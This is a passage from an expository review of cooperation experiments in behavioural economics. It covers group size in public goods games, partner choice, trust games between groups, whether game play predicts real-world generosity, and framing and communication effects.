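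In a group of four, a contributor has to rely on three people instead of one. With a 75% chance of another round, contributing is worthwhile if there is at least a one-third chance that all three others play grim. If they decide independently, each must be about 69% likely to play grim, compared with 33% for the single partner in a pair. In a group of ten with the same return of 0.4, cooperation would earn each member far more, but each of the nine others must still be about 74% likely to play grim.

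In a group, retaliation also harms people who cooperated. When someone in a pair retaliates by no longer cooperating, only the defector suffers. A player who withdraws 20 tokens from the four-person fund costs the free rider 8 tokens, but also costs the two other contributors 8 each, and they may then retaliate too. This is one reason the option to punish individuals made such a difference in Fehr and Gächter's experiments.

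Finally, members of a group may not know whom to blame. If they see only that the fund holds 60 of a possible 80 tokens, they can't tell whether one person kept all 20 of their tokens or all four kept 5 each.

Experiments on pairs suggest that poor information alone does not necessarily destroy cooperation. In an experiment by Masaki Aoyagi and colleagues, players received a report of their partner's choice that was wrong one time in ten. In the later games, 61% cooperated in the first round when only they saw the report about their partner, compared with 65% when the information was accurate. Players coped with errors by becoming more lenient, for example waiting for two or three bad reports before retaliating.

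Cooperation fell more when people lost a fixed partner. John Duffy and Jack Ochs used payoffs equivalent to 3, 2, 1 and 0, with a 90% chance of another round. Some people kept the same partner throughout a game, while others met a random, anonymous member of a group of 6 or 14 in each round. Such a group can in theory keep cooperating if anyone who meets a defector starts defecting against everyone, because the defection eventually spreads back to whoever started it. But cooperation held up only in the fixed pairs, and in both sizes of group it soon fell to roughly the level expected in a one-shot game.

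Names help to restore the threat. Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari had people play in groups of four, again with random partners. With practice, players cooperated more when they knew who had done what than when they saw everyone's choices without names. The table shows how often people who had this information cooperated in the second round:

| | Partner had defected in round 1 | Partner had cooperated in round 1 |
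|---|---|---|
| They had met in round 1 | 40% | 96% |
| They had not met | 62% | 89% |

People reacted most strongly to how their partner had treated them, but they also considered how the partner had treated others. A defector in such a group therefore risks losing the cooperation of people they have never met. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) similarly emphasises that cooperation in a large population depends on who interacts with whom, what they know about each other and how they can reward or punish.

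### Separating group size from the return on a contribution

Many social scientists have expected people to free ride more in larger groups. This is hard to test because adding people to a public goods game can also change the return on contributing. If the experimenter keeps multiplying the fund by 1.6, a contributor gets back 0.4 of each token in a group of four, 0.16 in a group of ten and 0.016 in a group of a hundred. People in the larger groups might contribute less only because they get less back.

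Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, therefore varied group size and the return separately. Larger groups did worse when the return fell as they grew. When the return stayed the same, size made no clear difference. One objection was that ten people are still a small group. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, went up to 100. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013), in *Cooperation in Small Groups*, calculated the average contributions in both studies, as a percentage of what players had:

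| Group size | 1988, return 0.3 | 1994, return 0.3 | 1988, return 0.75 | 1994, return 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | 18% | 50% | 43% |
| 10 | 29% | 26% | 46% | 44% |
| 40 | | 44% | | 39% |
| 100 | | 40% | | 38% |

At the low return, the largest groups contributed about twice as much as groups of four. At the high return, size made little difference.

A laboratory could not seat 100 people, so Isaac and colleagues let economics students log in over several days for each round and rewarded them with up to three extra points on their course grade. Anyone who missed a round counted as contributing nothing. In the groups of 100, students missed over a third of the decisions in later rounds, so those who took part gave considerably more than the group averages. The unusual reward doesn't seem to explain how much they gave, because 40 people at two universities who played for cash over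 a computer link contributed even more. But only three groups of 100 played at each rate of return on contributions.

The increase probably occurred because a constant return makes cooperation more valuable in larger groups. With a return of 0.3, each contributed token earns a total of 1.2 tokens for a group of four and 30 for a group of 100. Each student had 50 tokens a round, worth a cent each in the game's currency. Full cooperation would have gained each member 10 cents a round in a group of four and $14.50 in a group of 100. Someone who cares about the whole group's earnings therefore has much more reason to contribute in the larger group.

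Few public goods outside the laboratory become this much more valuable as people join. When Isaac and colleagues cut the return to 0.03 in groups of 40, contributions fell. In an experiment by Joachim Weimann and colleagues (2012), groups of 100 contributed 13% with a return of 0.02 and 23% with a return of 0.04. Games with such low returns are more like a large community in which each person gets back almost nothing from their own contribution.

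Experimenters can also hold the total benefit of cooperating constant. Gerald Marwell and David Schmitt (1972) did this in prisoner's dilemmas with two and three players and found less cooperation with three. Similarly, in market experiments, two sellers keep prices high more easily than four or five do.

Nosenzo and colleagues suspected that larger groups raise the benefit of cooperating but make cooperation harder to maintain. They had 364 students play ten rounds in fixed groups. With a return of 0.3, groups of eight contributed 23% and groups of four 11%. With a return of 0.75, groups of two, three, four and eight all started at around 75%, but contributions fell faster in larger groups, and pairs contributed the most overall and groups of eight the least.

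Conditional cooperation could produce this pattern. If 30% of people are free riders, as in Fischbacher and colleagues' experiment, about 49% of pairs contain none, compared with 24% of groups of four and 6% of groups of eight. A larger group is therefore much more likely to include someone whose free riding leads the others to stop contributing. People in small groups may also think, with good reason, that their behaviour influences the others.

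### Choosing partners

A person who can leave a defector doesn't need to punish everyone else. David Rand, Samuel Arbesman and Nicholas Christakis tested this in *Dynamic social networks promote cooperation in experiments with humans* (2011). Each player was connected to several others in a network. In each round, a player either paid to benefit all of their neighbours or did nothing, so, as in a public goods game, they couldn't withhold help from one free rider without withholding it from everyone.

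Cooperation declined both in networks where the connections never changed and in networks where the experimenters reshuffled them at random every round. It also declined when players could only occasionally make or break connections themselves, but it stayed high when they could do so often. Players tended to drop defectors and connect to cooperators, so someone who defected could expect to lose partners. Being able to choose partners therefore sustained cooperation only when players could act on that choice before cooperation collapsed.

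Leaving can also protect defectors if they can start again with someone who knows nothing about them. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment by Dorothée Honhon and Kyle Hyndman in which letting players end a relationship and continue with a new partner reduced cooperation. Certain reputation systems reversed this effect, and the most effective kept objective information about players from one game to the next. In Rand and colleagues' networks, players deciding whether to connect to someone knew what that person had done in the previous round.

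The reasoning behind cooperation in pairs carries over to groups whose members can recognise a defector and withdraw from that person alone, but not to groups whose members see only total contributions and can respond only by giving less. Levels of cooperation carry over even less reliably, because adding people changes both the benefit and the risk of cooperating. The cooperation rate in pairs poorly predicts the rate in a group of eight, even when each token contributed brings the contributor the same return.

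### When a group acts as one player

Companies, families and governments also deal with one another as groups. The members of each group have to agree on a single choice, and a game between two groups may still have only two players.

*Beyond the group mind* (Tim Wildschut and colleagues, 2003) reviews 130 comparisons between groups and individuals in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Groups were generally more competitive towards each other than individuals were. The paper attributes this to greater fear and greed. People expect another group to be more aggressive than another person would be, so they defect to protect themselves. Members of a group can also encourage one another to pursue the group's gain at the other side's expense, and none of them has to take the blame alone.

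Consistent with this account, the difference was larger when the conflict of interest was severe and when members had to reach a joint decision. It was smaller when the experimenters made the opponent reciprocate, as tit for tat does, than when the opponent always cooperated. An opponent who always cooperates gives a group nothing to fear but is easy to exploit, so greed probably explains much of the competitiveness in that case. A reciprocating opponent retaliates when exploited. The threat of retaliation that sustains cooperation between two people therefore seems to restrain groups too.

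The difference between individuals and groups was also larger when the two sides could talk freely. This is compatible with the commons experiments, in which talk helped people cooperate, because the people talking in those experiments belonged to the same group. The difference would also grow if talk helped both individuals and groups but helped individuals more.

Tamar Kugler and colleagues (2007) made a similar comparison with the trust game in *Trust between individuals and groups*. The sender and the trustee could each be one person or a group of three. Groups sent less money than individuals and expected to get less back. As trustees, however, groups returned the same fraction on average as individuals, so researchers can't assume that a group will behave like an unusually selfish person in every game.

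### Recording how a group agrees

A group's transfer in the trust game doesn't show how its members decided on it. In a group of three, all may have wanted to send half the money, or one may have talked the others into it. Researchers can analyse recordings of the discussion, but this takes a lot of work. The Collective Trust Game, which researchers at the University of Göttingen introduced in 2022, instead makes players reach agreement by moving around a screen.

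In the pilot, each group had three investors and one trustee, who joined from their own computers and could not see, hear or talk to one another. Each player controlled an avatar on a field of hexagons. A round in the standard version works as follows:

1. The investors start on a hexagon marked 0. Others stand for amounts up to 72 cents, in steps of 12.
2. They have about 30 seconds to move from one hexagon to the next. Each avatar leaves a short tail that shows its last move, so a player can suggest an amount by heading towards it, and can wait for the others or turn back.
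3. If all three are on the same hexagon when time runs out, they invest that amount. If not, they invest nothing and pay a penalty of 24 cents.
4. The program triples the investment, and the trustee moves to a hexagon that shows what share to return, in sixths.

If the investors agree to send 36 cents, the trustee receives 108 cents. If the trustee chooses to return three sixths of that, the investors get back 54 cents and make a profit of 18 cents.

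The software records every move, so researchers can see who moved first, who followed and how long the group took to settle. The designers define collective trust as a shared willingness to be vulnerable that group members develop together. They expect groups that develop it to agree faster over time, with fewer changes of direction.

Sixteen people in four groups played 15 rounds. Investments averaged 27 cents in the first round, 39 in the seventh and 42 in the last, but with only four groups these differences were not statistically significant. Investors made their last move after about 12 seconds on average and seldom changed direction. Trustees most often returned four sixths, which doubled the investors' money. Higher investments were associated with larger returned shares in the same round, but a larger returned share did not predict a larger investment in the next. The designers present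 these figures only to illustrate what researchers could analyse.

The screen layout itself may have raised investments, because the highest amounts were in the middle and most players said they felt an urge to gather there. Researchers could test this by putting the highest amounts at the edge for half of the groups.

The penalty creates a harder problem, because an investor who distrusts the trustee may still follow the others to avoid losing 24 cents. Faster agreement could then mean only that the group has learned to coordinate, or that two members have learned to follow the third. To distinguish this from shared trust, researchers could ask each investor before every round to state privately how much they would like to send and what they expect back. The avatars would converge in either case, but the private answers should converge only if the investors have come to trust the trustee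 together.

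## Whether play predicts behaviour outside the game

Researchers can record every move in a game, but most care more about what the players do outside it. To find out whether play predicts that behaviour, they have to observe the same people in both settings. They also have to decide what to predict: which of two people is more likely to help a stranger, which of two villages shares more food, or how a new rule would change behaviour in either village. A game may be good for one of these purposes and useless for another.

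### Seven games and a request for help

The economists Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez ran an experiment to test whether individuals' play in games predicts their behaviour outside them. They described it in a working paper, *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015). The published version also contains a meta-analysis of earlier studies (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019).

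In 2012, researchers recruited 363 people, mostly current and former students, to come to a laboratory at the London School of Economics on three days of the same week.

1. On the first day, participants rated how often they had done each of 20 kind things, such as giving money to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings.
2. On the second day, they played seven one-shot games for £10 each: two versions each of the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, and a four-person public goods game with a return of 0.5. The experimenters paid them for one game chosen at random.
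3. On the third day, they chose between consumer products, which had nothing to do with generosity. The experimenters paid each of them £30, partly in small coins, and let them leave about three minutes apart. Outside, each participant met a research assistant who made one of five requests.

| Request | People asked | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Help carry two large, light boxes to the basement | 50 | 88% |
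| Lend a phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Give to the laboratory's research fund | 48 | 50% |

The games involved eight decisions, such as how much to send as an investor and how much to return as a trustee. Pairing these with the five requests gives 40 correlations, only one of which was statistically significant. People who sent more in the trust game gave more to the children's charity, with a correlation of 0.54. But 40 tests at the usual 5% level will produce about two false positives even if no real relationships exist. According to an LSE summary, no correlation was significant after a correction for the number of tests.

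Participants were fairly consistent in the laboratory. Two thirds of the correlations between game decisions were significant, and most of those were positive. Three of the eight decisions also correlated with how kind people said they had been in the past, though none of these correlations was above 0.2.

The experiment was too small to show that games predict nothing. Each participant received only one request, so even the largest group had only 73 people, and some game decisions came from just half of them. A group of 73 gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.32 or higher, and the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14 requires about 400 people. However, the correlations switched between positive and negative without any clear pattern, which would be surprising if there were a weak but consistent link.

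### What other studies found

The meta-analysis *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) found an average correlation of 0.14 between play and behaviour outside the laboratory, and 39.7% of the correlations were statistically significant. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that one measure explains in the other, so a typical game explained about 2% of the differences in how people behaved elsewhere. If both behaviours followed a bell curve, someone who was more generous than average in a game would have a 54% chance of being more generous than average outside it, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

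If games were unrelated to outside behaviour, only about 5% of the correlations should have been significant, so some of the links are probably real. In their working paper, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez list Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt's study of fishing (2011) and Devesh Rustagi and colleagues' study of forests (2010) among those that found significant correlations. They class Dean Karlan's study of loan repayment (2005) as mixed, and other researchers found no link.

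Studies that find a link may also be easier to publish. Most of these researchers compared one game with one kind of behaviour, so they had a lot of room to choose a favourable comparison. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, point out that researchers who find no correlation can say the game was never meant to predict that behaviour, while those who find one can easily think of an analogy to justify it. Researchers have compared these games with activities as varied as fishing for shrimp, drinking beer and registering library books.

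Navarro-Martinez and Pirla therefore collected experts' expectations from published papers and a survey of experimental economists. The experts most strongly associated the dictator game with charity, the public goods game with groups and teams, the ultimatum game with negotiations, and the trust game with social and household life. This makes the London result harder to dismiss, because two of the five requests were for donations to charity, which experts most expect the dictator game to predict.

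### How noise hides a link

A weak correlation doesn't necessarily mean that two things are weakly related, because researchers may have measured one or both of them badly. Someone's choice in a game partly reflects a passing mood or a misread instruction. Whether they give to a collector in the street may depend on whether they are late for a train. Such accidents add to the differences between people on both measures without making high scores on one go with high scores on the other. If the accidents are unrelated to each other and to people's lasting tendencies, the correlation shrinks according to this formula:

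observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the outside behaviour)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in a measure that comes from lasting differences between people. If the true correlation is 0.4, and reliability is 0.5 for a single game decision and 0.3 for a single act outside the laboratory, the researcher will observe a correlation of 0.4 × √(0.5 × 0.3), or about 0.15, which is close to the average in the meta-analysis.

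Averaging several measurements helps because some of the accidents cancel out. If each measurement has a reliability of r, the average of k of them has a reliability of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). In the same example, averaging would have these effects:

| What the researcher measures | Reliability of game measure | Reliability of outside measure | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision, one act | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
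| Eight decisions, one act | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| One decision, ten acts | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Eight decisions, ten acts | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.34 |

Recording more acts helps more than adding games in this example, because a single act is a noisier measure than a single game. The correlation can't exceed 0.4, however many acts and games the researcher averages.

The formula alone can't show that noise causes the weak correlation. An observed correlation of 0.14 implies a true one of 0.36 if the reliabilities of the two measures are 0.5 and 0.3, but only 0.18 if both are 0.8. Researchers therefore have to measure reliability or, better, average over many decisions and check whether the correlation rises.

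Haesevoets and colleagues did the latter with 178 Belgian psychology students. The students played eight versions each of the prisoner's dilemma, the commons game and the public goods game, with different stakes and different gains from cooperating. They also completed 12 measures of helpful behaviour, covering blood donation, volunteering, gifts to charity, commuting, care for the environment and political activity. The table shows the correlations, averaged wherever a column covers single decisions or single behaviours:

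| | One decision, one behaviour | Eight decisions, one behaviour | One decision, all 12 behaviours | Eight decisions, all 12 behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Public goods game | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Commons game | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Averaging the decisions helped most in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player has only two options and a single choice is a weak measure of how cooperative they are. In the public goods game, a student's eight contributions were so similar that one was almost as informative as all eight. Combining the 12 behaviours helped in both games. It also raised the correlation for social value orientation, which already combines six choices, from an average of 0.20 to 0.35.

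The commons game predicted very little, but noise doesn't explain this, because its eight decisions had a combined reliability of 0.93, higher than the 0.80 for the prisoner's dilemma. Haesevoets and colleagues suggest that the students were too cooperative for the game to distinguish between them, since they left 68% of the pool untouched on average. They also suggest that everyone has heard of overfishing and knows what taking too much leads to.

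Even for the other two games, the link isn't strong after correcting for noise. The 12 combined behaviours had a reliability of 0.81. Correcting for the noise that remained after averaging would raise the correlation to about 0.35 for the prisoner's dilemma and 0.32 for the public goods game, so play would still explain only 10% to 12% of the variation in helpful behaviour. These corrected figures may be somewhat low, because the students made all eight decisions in one session, and a mood or misunderstanding that affected all eight would look like a lasting tendency.

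A bigger problem is that Haesevoets and colleagues never observed how helpful the students were. They relied on what students said they did or would do, in questionnaires that most of them filled in just before the games. A student who wanted to make a good impression could do so in both the questionnaires and the games. Some questions did ask for a commitment. For example, students who were interested in giving blood had to leave their name and address. Still, in London, too, play was weakly related to what people said about themselves, but it was unrelated to what they did when someone asked for help. Self-reports may well make the games look more predictive than they are.

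*Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports an experiment that tracked people's helpful behaviour every day for two weeks. The same people played three games on seven occasions, so that passing moods could average out. Play had a low correlation with any single act, but it became a much better predictor as the researchers combined more games and more acts. This is good evidence that games capture some general tendency, although it depends on people's own accounts of their days. Researchers could test this more strictly by making several staged requests of each participant, in different places and weeks apart, and counting how often each person helped.

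### Making the game more like the street

The correlations may also be weak because generosity depends heavily on the situation, and a bare game leaves out most of the details that affect it. If so, adding details from a particular situation to the game should help researchers predict what people will do in that situation.

Wang and Navarro-Martinez tested this with 440 people, mainly current and former students at a university in Barcelona. Some acted as dictators with about €5, in one or two of four games:

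1. The dictator divided the money with another participant, as in the standard game.
2. The recipient was a medical charity instead.
3. The dictator first had to earn the money by typing sequences of characters into a computer, and could then give some of it to the charity.
4. The dictator earned the money, received it in coins and met a woman with a donation bucket at the laboratory door, who asked for a contribution to the charity.

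A few days later, the participants came back for unrelated tasks and received €15 in small notes and coins. As they crossed a square on their way out, a woman asked them to donate to a different charity. A few weeks after that, they received an email linking to volunteering opportunities, and the researchers recorded which pages they opened and whether they expressed interest.

| Game | Average gift | Gave nothing | Correlation with donation in the square | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
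|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | €1.38 | 25% | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Charity | €2.24 | 15% | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Charity, earned money | €1.34 | 47% | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Charity, earned money, face to face | €1.21 | 40% | 0.65 | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0.65 is very high for two separate acts of generosity. It means the most realistic game explained over 40% of the variation in donations. Most of the improvement came when people had to earn the money. Replacing the other participant with a charity made no difference on its own, probably because people gave so generously when they had been handed the money. Those who gave nothing in the square had given the charity an average of €1.96 in the second game. Meeting the collector in person raised the correlation only slightly, and the increase could easily be due to chance.

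Wang and Navarro-Martinez added the features in a fixed order, so they can't say how much earning the money would matter when the recipient is another student. They also had some people skip the games, and these people donated similar amounts in the square, so playing didn't change how much people gave on average. It might still have made individuals more consistent, if someone who had refused the first collector felt comfortable refusing the second, or if someone who had given a euro gave another.

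The most realistic game resembles the situation it predicts so closely that it may measure little else. The two collectors carried similar buckets and used almost the same words. The results show that people who give to one such collector tend to give to another, but giving in the game was unrelated to interest in volunteering. If the game measured general generosity more accurately than the standard game, it should have correlated more strongly with both giving to the other collector and interest in volunteering.

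But no measure could have predicted both behaviours well, because the behaviours were unrelated. Among 366 people, the correlation between donating in the square and being interested in volunteering was 0.02. If both had reflected the same lasting trait, even with a reliability of just 0.3, the correlation would have been about 0.3. Clicking links in an email is a poor measure of willingness to volunteer, since many people may have ignored the message. Still, the result suggests that any single act, whether in a laboratory or a town square, is weak evidence of how generous a person is in general.

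The standard dictator game is a weak predictor of specific acts, and personality questionnaires of the kind psychologists have used for decades did no better. Wang and Navarro-Martinez also measured five broad personality traits and four aspects of empathy, and none had a correlation above 0.13 with donations or 0.15 with interest in volunteering.

Whether to add realism depends on the purpose. A charity that wants to know who will give to its collectors should use a game with earned money and a collector. Wang and Navarro-Martinez accept that games without such details can be a good way to measure a general tendency, if researchers combine several of them.

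### Predicting what communities do

A game that is a poor predictor of how individuals behave may still distinguish between communities, because averaging over many players removes much of the noise. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* (Smith, Dyble and colleagues, 2016) compares play with food sharing among the Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines who live in camps and often move between them.

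The researchers gave 290 adults in 18 camps two games about rice, which the Agta regularly eat and share. Each player saw photographs of themselves and up to ten others from their camp. In the sharing game, they received wooden tokens, each worth 125 grams of rice, and placed each one on their own picture or someone else's. There was always one token too few for everyone to get one. In the taking game, the other people's pictures already had one or two tokens on them, and the player could take as many as they liked.

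In six of the camps, the researchers also asked households every evening who had given them food and who they had given food to. In three of these camps, households mostly shared with those who shared with them, but in the other three this pattern was weaker and not statistically significant.

| | Camps with reciprocal sharing | Other camps |
|---|---|---|
| Rice kept in the sharing game | 68% | 91% |
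| Rice taken from others in the taking game | 67% | 88% |

Play therefore matched daily life, at least in comparisons between camps. Smith and colleagues note that earlier researchers who ran anonymous games in small-scale societies had found little correspondence between the two. They attribute their own result to games that let people share food with neighbours they knew, as the Agta do every day.

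Players in one camp kept 27% of the rice on average, while those in another kept all of it. Differences between camps accounted for about 43% of the variation in how much people kept. By the averaging formula above, a single player's choice is a rough guide to how their camp plays, with a reliability of 0.43, but the average of 16 players, the typical number per camp, has a reliability of about 0.92.

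The match with real food sharing is less certain than it appears from these numbers, because the 131 players came from only six camps, three of each kind. The camps with reciprocal sharing were also about twice as large and had more stable membership. Across 11 camps, players kept less rice where membership was more stable. Smith and colleagues think people are more willing to give when they expect to keep the same neighbours long enough to get something back.

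If they are right, how people play reflects their camp's circumstances at least as much as their character. Someone who moved from an unstable camp to a stable one might start sharing more, both in the game and in real life. Smith and colleagues also compared camps rather than individuals, so their comparison can't show whether the most generous players in a camp shared the most food. Similarly, Herrmann and colleagues' comparison of antisocial punishment across cities can't show which students in Athens are likely to dodge bus fares.

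### Camerer's defence of laboratory results

Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, summarise the economist Colin Camerer's reply to Levitt and List, who argued that laboratory experiments exaggerate people's concern for others.

Camerer argues that the special features of the laboratory affect behaviour less than Levitt and List suggest. Experimenters can also change most of these features, for example by raising the stakes, recruiting professionals or describing a realistic situation, although they usually can't avoid telling people that they are in an experiment. He says there is no evidence that experiments designed to mirror a particular setting fail to predict behaviour in it. The later Barcelona experiments support this claim. List's card dealers are harder to reconcile with it, because they rewarded generous buyers less at their stalls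 than in a laboratory version of the same market.

Camerer also distinguishes two reasons for running an experiment. Someone who wants to advise a government needs results that hold where the policy will apply. A scientist looking for general principles has no particular place in mind, and for that purpose Camerer considers whether the laboratory generalises to the field "both irrelevant and often unknowable and distracting".

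Kessler and Vesterlund reject this last step, because a principle that holds only in the laboratory is not general. But they think critics ask too much when they expect the size of an effect to carry over. If a right to punish raises contributions by eight tokens in an experiment, it will raise them by the same amount elsewhere only if no difference between the two settings changes its effect. The direction will carry over as long as those differences don't reverse the effect. Kessler and Vesterlund add that Levitt and List also expect the direction of most laboratory results to hold outside the laboratory, so the two sides disagree less than it seems.

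Camerer's argument from general principles works better for some uses of games than for others. An economist who tests whether people always maximise their own income needs only to show that they sometimes don't, and can do so in a laboratory as well as anywhere else. But a researcher who says that a participant has a lasting concern for others is making a claim about how that person will behave elsewhere. Such claims are common. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla examined 52 papers in leading economics journals that used bare games and no outside data, and 34 of them named a real-world setting that the authors expected the games to relate to.

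### Predicting the effect of a rule

Researchers who use games to test rules need to know only whether a change that increases cooperation in the laboratory also does so outside it. They have to run the same comparison in both settings to find out.

Coppock and Green (2014), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, reanalysed social science experiments that researchers had run in parallel in the laboratory and the field. The effects in the two settings had a rank correlation of 0.73, so changes that had larger effects in the laboratory generally had larger effects in the field.

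This doesn't mean that games predict the effects of rules five times as well as they predict individuals. Each effect is a difference between averages, which removes most of the noise that weakens correlations between individuals. Rank correlation also compares only the order of the effects, not their size. If three changes had effects of 1, 2 and 3 in the laboratory and 10, 20 and 300 in the field, the rank correlation would be perfect. Coppock and Green warn that researchers' ad hoc choices of what to compare may distort the figure, and their review covers social science experiments in general, not cooperation games in particular.

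In *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, Al-Ubaydli and List conclude that researchers need to run more field experiments that connect the laboratory and the field before they can say much about how well laboratory results generalise. That seems right for rules about cooperation, because punishment already has different effects in different laboratories. A fishing community considering fines would do better to try them on part of its waters first than to trust an average from student groups.

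## How far results depend on the design of the game

Punishment raised contributions in Boston but not in Muscat, although the game was the same. Results can also change when similar people play a slightly different game. Experimenters have to decide what to call the game, how to describe the choices, how many rounds to run and whether players can talk, so two experiments on the same question can disagree even if neither contains a mistake.

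### The name of the game

Even a game's name can affect how people play it. In 2004 Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross published two experiments, one with American college students and one with Israeli pilots and their instructors. Everyone played several rounds of the same prisoner's dilemma, but the experimenters called it the "Community Game" for some players and the "Wall Street Game" for others. The name affected players' choices far more than people predicted. Players' reputations did not help predict who would cooperate.

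According to *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023), which reviews experiments of this kind, cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher in the Community Game, but only 48 people played. Later comparisons of a friendly name with a commercial or official one have mostly found smaller effects:

| Year | Game | Players | Names | Difference in cooperation (percentage points) |
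|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Prisoner's dilemma | 48 | Community, Wall Street | +34.6 |
| 2012 | Prisoner's dilemma | 448 | Community, Wall Street | +18.5 |
| 2015 | Prisoner's dilemma | 52 | Community, Banker | −8.9 |
| 2020 | Prisoner's dilemma | 204 | Community, Stock Exchange | +10.7 |
| 2009 | Public goods game | 93 | Community, Stock Exchange | −0.5 |
| 2014 | Public goods game | 528 | Teamwork, Paying Taxes | +8.7 |

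The average difference, weighted by the number of players, is about 16 points in the prisoner's dilemmas and 7 in the public goods games. Experiments that compared a named game with an unnamed one have found no significant difference, but most of them were small.

A game's name could change what players want or what they expect others to do. In their 2012 experiment, Tore Ellingsen and colleagues separated these possibilities by having some pairs choose at the same time and others in turn, so that the second player already knew what the first had done. The name made a difference only when both players chose at the same time, which suggests that it works by changing expectations. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2019) found further evidence for this when they described a choice as either giving or taking. The wording changed behaviour and beliefs in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator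 game, where the recipient makes no choice to predict. Dictators in List's experiment did give less when they could take money, but he had changed their options as well as the wording.

*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* also reports a new experiment with 188 people in Zurich. Over ten rounds of a public goods game, players contributed more when it was called the "Community Game" than when it was called the "Wall Street Game". The name had no clear effect on a one-shot contribution or on a contribution table like the one Fischbacher and colleagues used. The table result makes sense if names change what players expect others to contribute, because each row of the table already gives that amount. But there were only two sessions under each name, and people in a session played with one another repeatedly, so one unusually generous session could have produced the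 difference over ten rounds.

### One set of payoffs, two descriptions

Experimenters can also change the entire description of a game without changing any payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 dollars, cooperating costs a player one dollar and gives the partner two. An experimenter could describe cooperating as contributing to a common fund.

Buso, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Testing isomorphic invariance across social dilemma games*, compared the two descriptions in an experiment with 384 students at Luiss University in Italy. Under both descriptions, all the students could see the same table of payoffs while they chose. In pairs, each player got 432 points if both cooperated fully and 240 if neither did. Compared with cooperating fully, holding back everything gained a player 24 points and lowered the partner's score by 216, whatever the partner chose.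 More points meant a better chance of winning €14 instead of €4.

Half of the students read a prisoner's dilemma, in which they chose between options labelled with letters. The others read that they had 240 tokens and could invest some of them in a joint project. Both versions allowed partial cooperation, so the table below shows the average degree of cooperation:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
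|---|---|---|
| Pairs, first round | 59% | 42% |
| Groups of three, first round | 38% | 32% |
| All choices | 50% | 35% |

The difference in the first round was clear for pairs, but for groups of three it could easily have been due to chance. Students also expected their partners to cooperate less in the public goods version. Buso and colleagues suggest that people who start with tokens feel they own them and see a contribution as a loss. If so, that feeling outweighed any encouragement from the words "joint project".

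This complicates comparisons between pairs and groups, because researchers usually study pairs with a prisoner's dilemma and groups with a public goods game. In this experiment, cooperation was 27 percentage points lower in groups of three with the public goods game than in pairs with the prisoner's dilemma. When pairs and groups were given the same description, the difference was 22 points for the prisoner's dilemma and 10 for the public goods game. Even these figures don't isolate the effect of group size, because the groups of three also had fewer options and a lower return on cooperating.

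### Talking and seeing a face

Letting players talk tends to raise cooperation, even when nobody can enforce a promise and the payoffs stay the same. David Sally (1995) combined more than 100 experiments and found that face-to-face discussion raised cooperation by 40 percentage points or more on average. Daniel Balliet (2010) put the average effect of communication at about one standard deviation. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could communicate was more cooperative than about 84% of those who couldn't. The effect was about 1.2 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion but less than half a standard deviation for written messages. An online experiment with a chat window may therefore understate how much talking in person would raise cooperation.

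People who meet can make promises and see each other's faces. In *Real-time Facial Communication Restores Cooperation After Defection in Social Dilemmas*, Oudah and Wooders (2026) studied facial communication without words. They recruited 172 students in Abu Dhabi, who played a prisoner's dilemma in fixed pairs for at least 30 rounds, after which each round had a 10% chance of being the last.

A webcam recorded each player's face, and software scored seven emotions from 0 to 100. In one version of the game, players saw a simple cartoon of their partner's strongest emotion if it scored above 60, and a neutral face otherwise. The cartoon updated continuously and hid the partner's race and attractiveness. In the other version, the software still recorded faces, but players saw no cartoon.

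Seeing the cartoon raised a typical player's chance of cooperating from about 67% to 76%. The log-odds of cooperating rose by 0.47, which means the odds (the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting) were multiplied by 1.6.

Players who could see a face were more likely to cooperate after either player had defected, and they rated their partners as more forgiving. Seeing a face made little difference after either player had cooperated. Oudah and Wooders think a sad face after a defection may look like regret, which makes it easier to give the partner another chance.

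It is plausible that seeing a partner's face makes players more forgiving, but many of the rounds after a defection come from pairs stuck in mutual defection. If more of the pairs without faces got stuck for some other reason, they would cooperate less after a defection even if faces had no effect on forgiveness. When the researchers accounted for what both players had done in the previous round, the effect of seeing a face fell from 0.47 to 0.19.

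The two groups of students may also have differed from the start, because those who saw faces played in May and June 2023 and those who didn't played in November. The statistical model has only 86 player numbers for 172 players, which suggests that it combined the data of two different people under each number. This would make the result look too certain. If players differ as much as the model estimates, a comparison of two separate groups of 86 has a margin of error of at least 0.43, not the reported 0.14. The true effect could be close to zero. A repeat of the experiment could avoid the timing problem by randomly choosing which pairs in each session see faces.

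### Fourteen features at once

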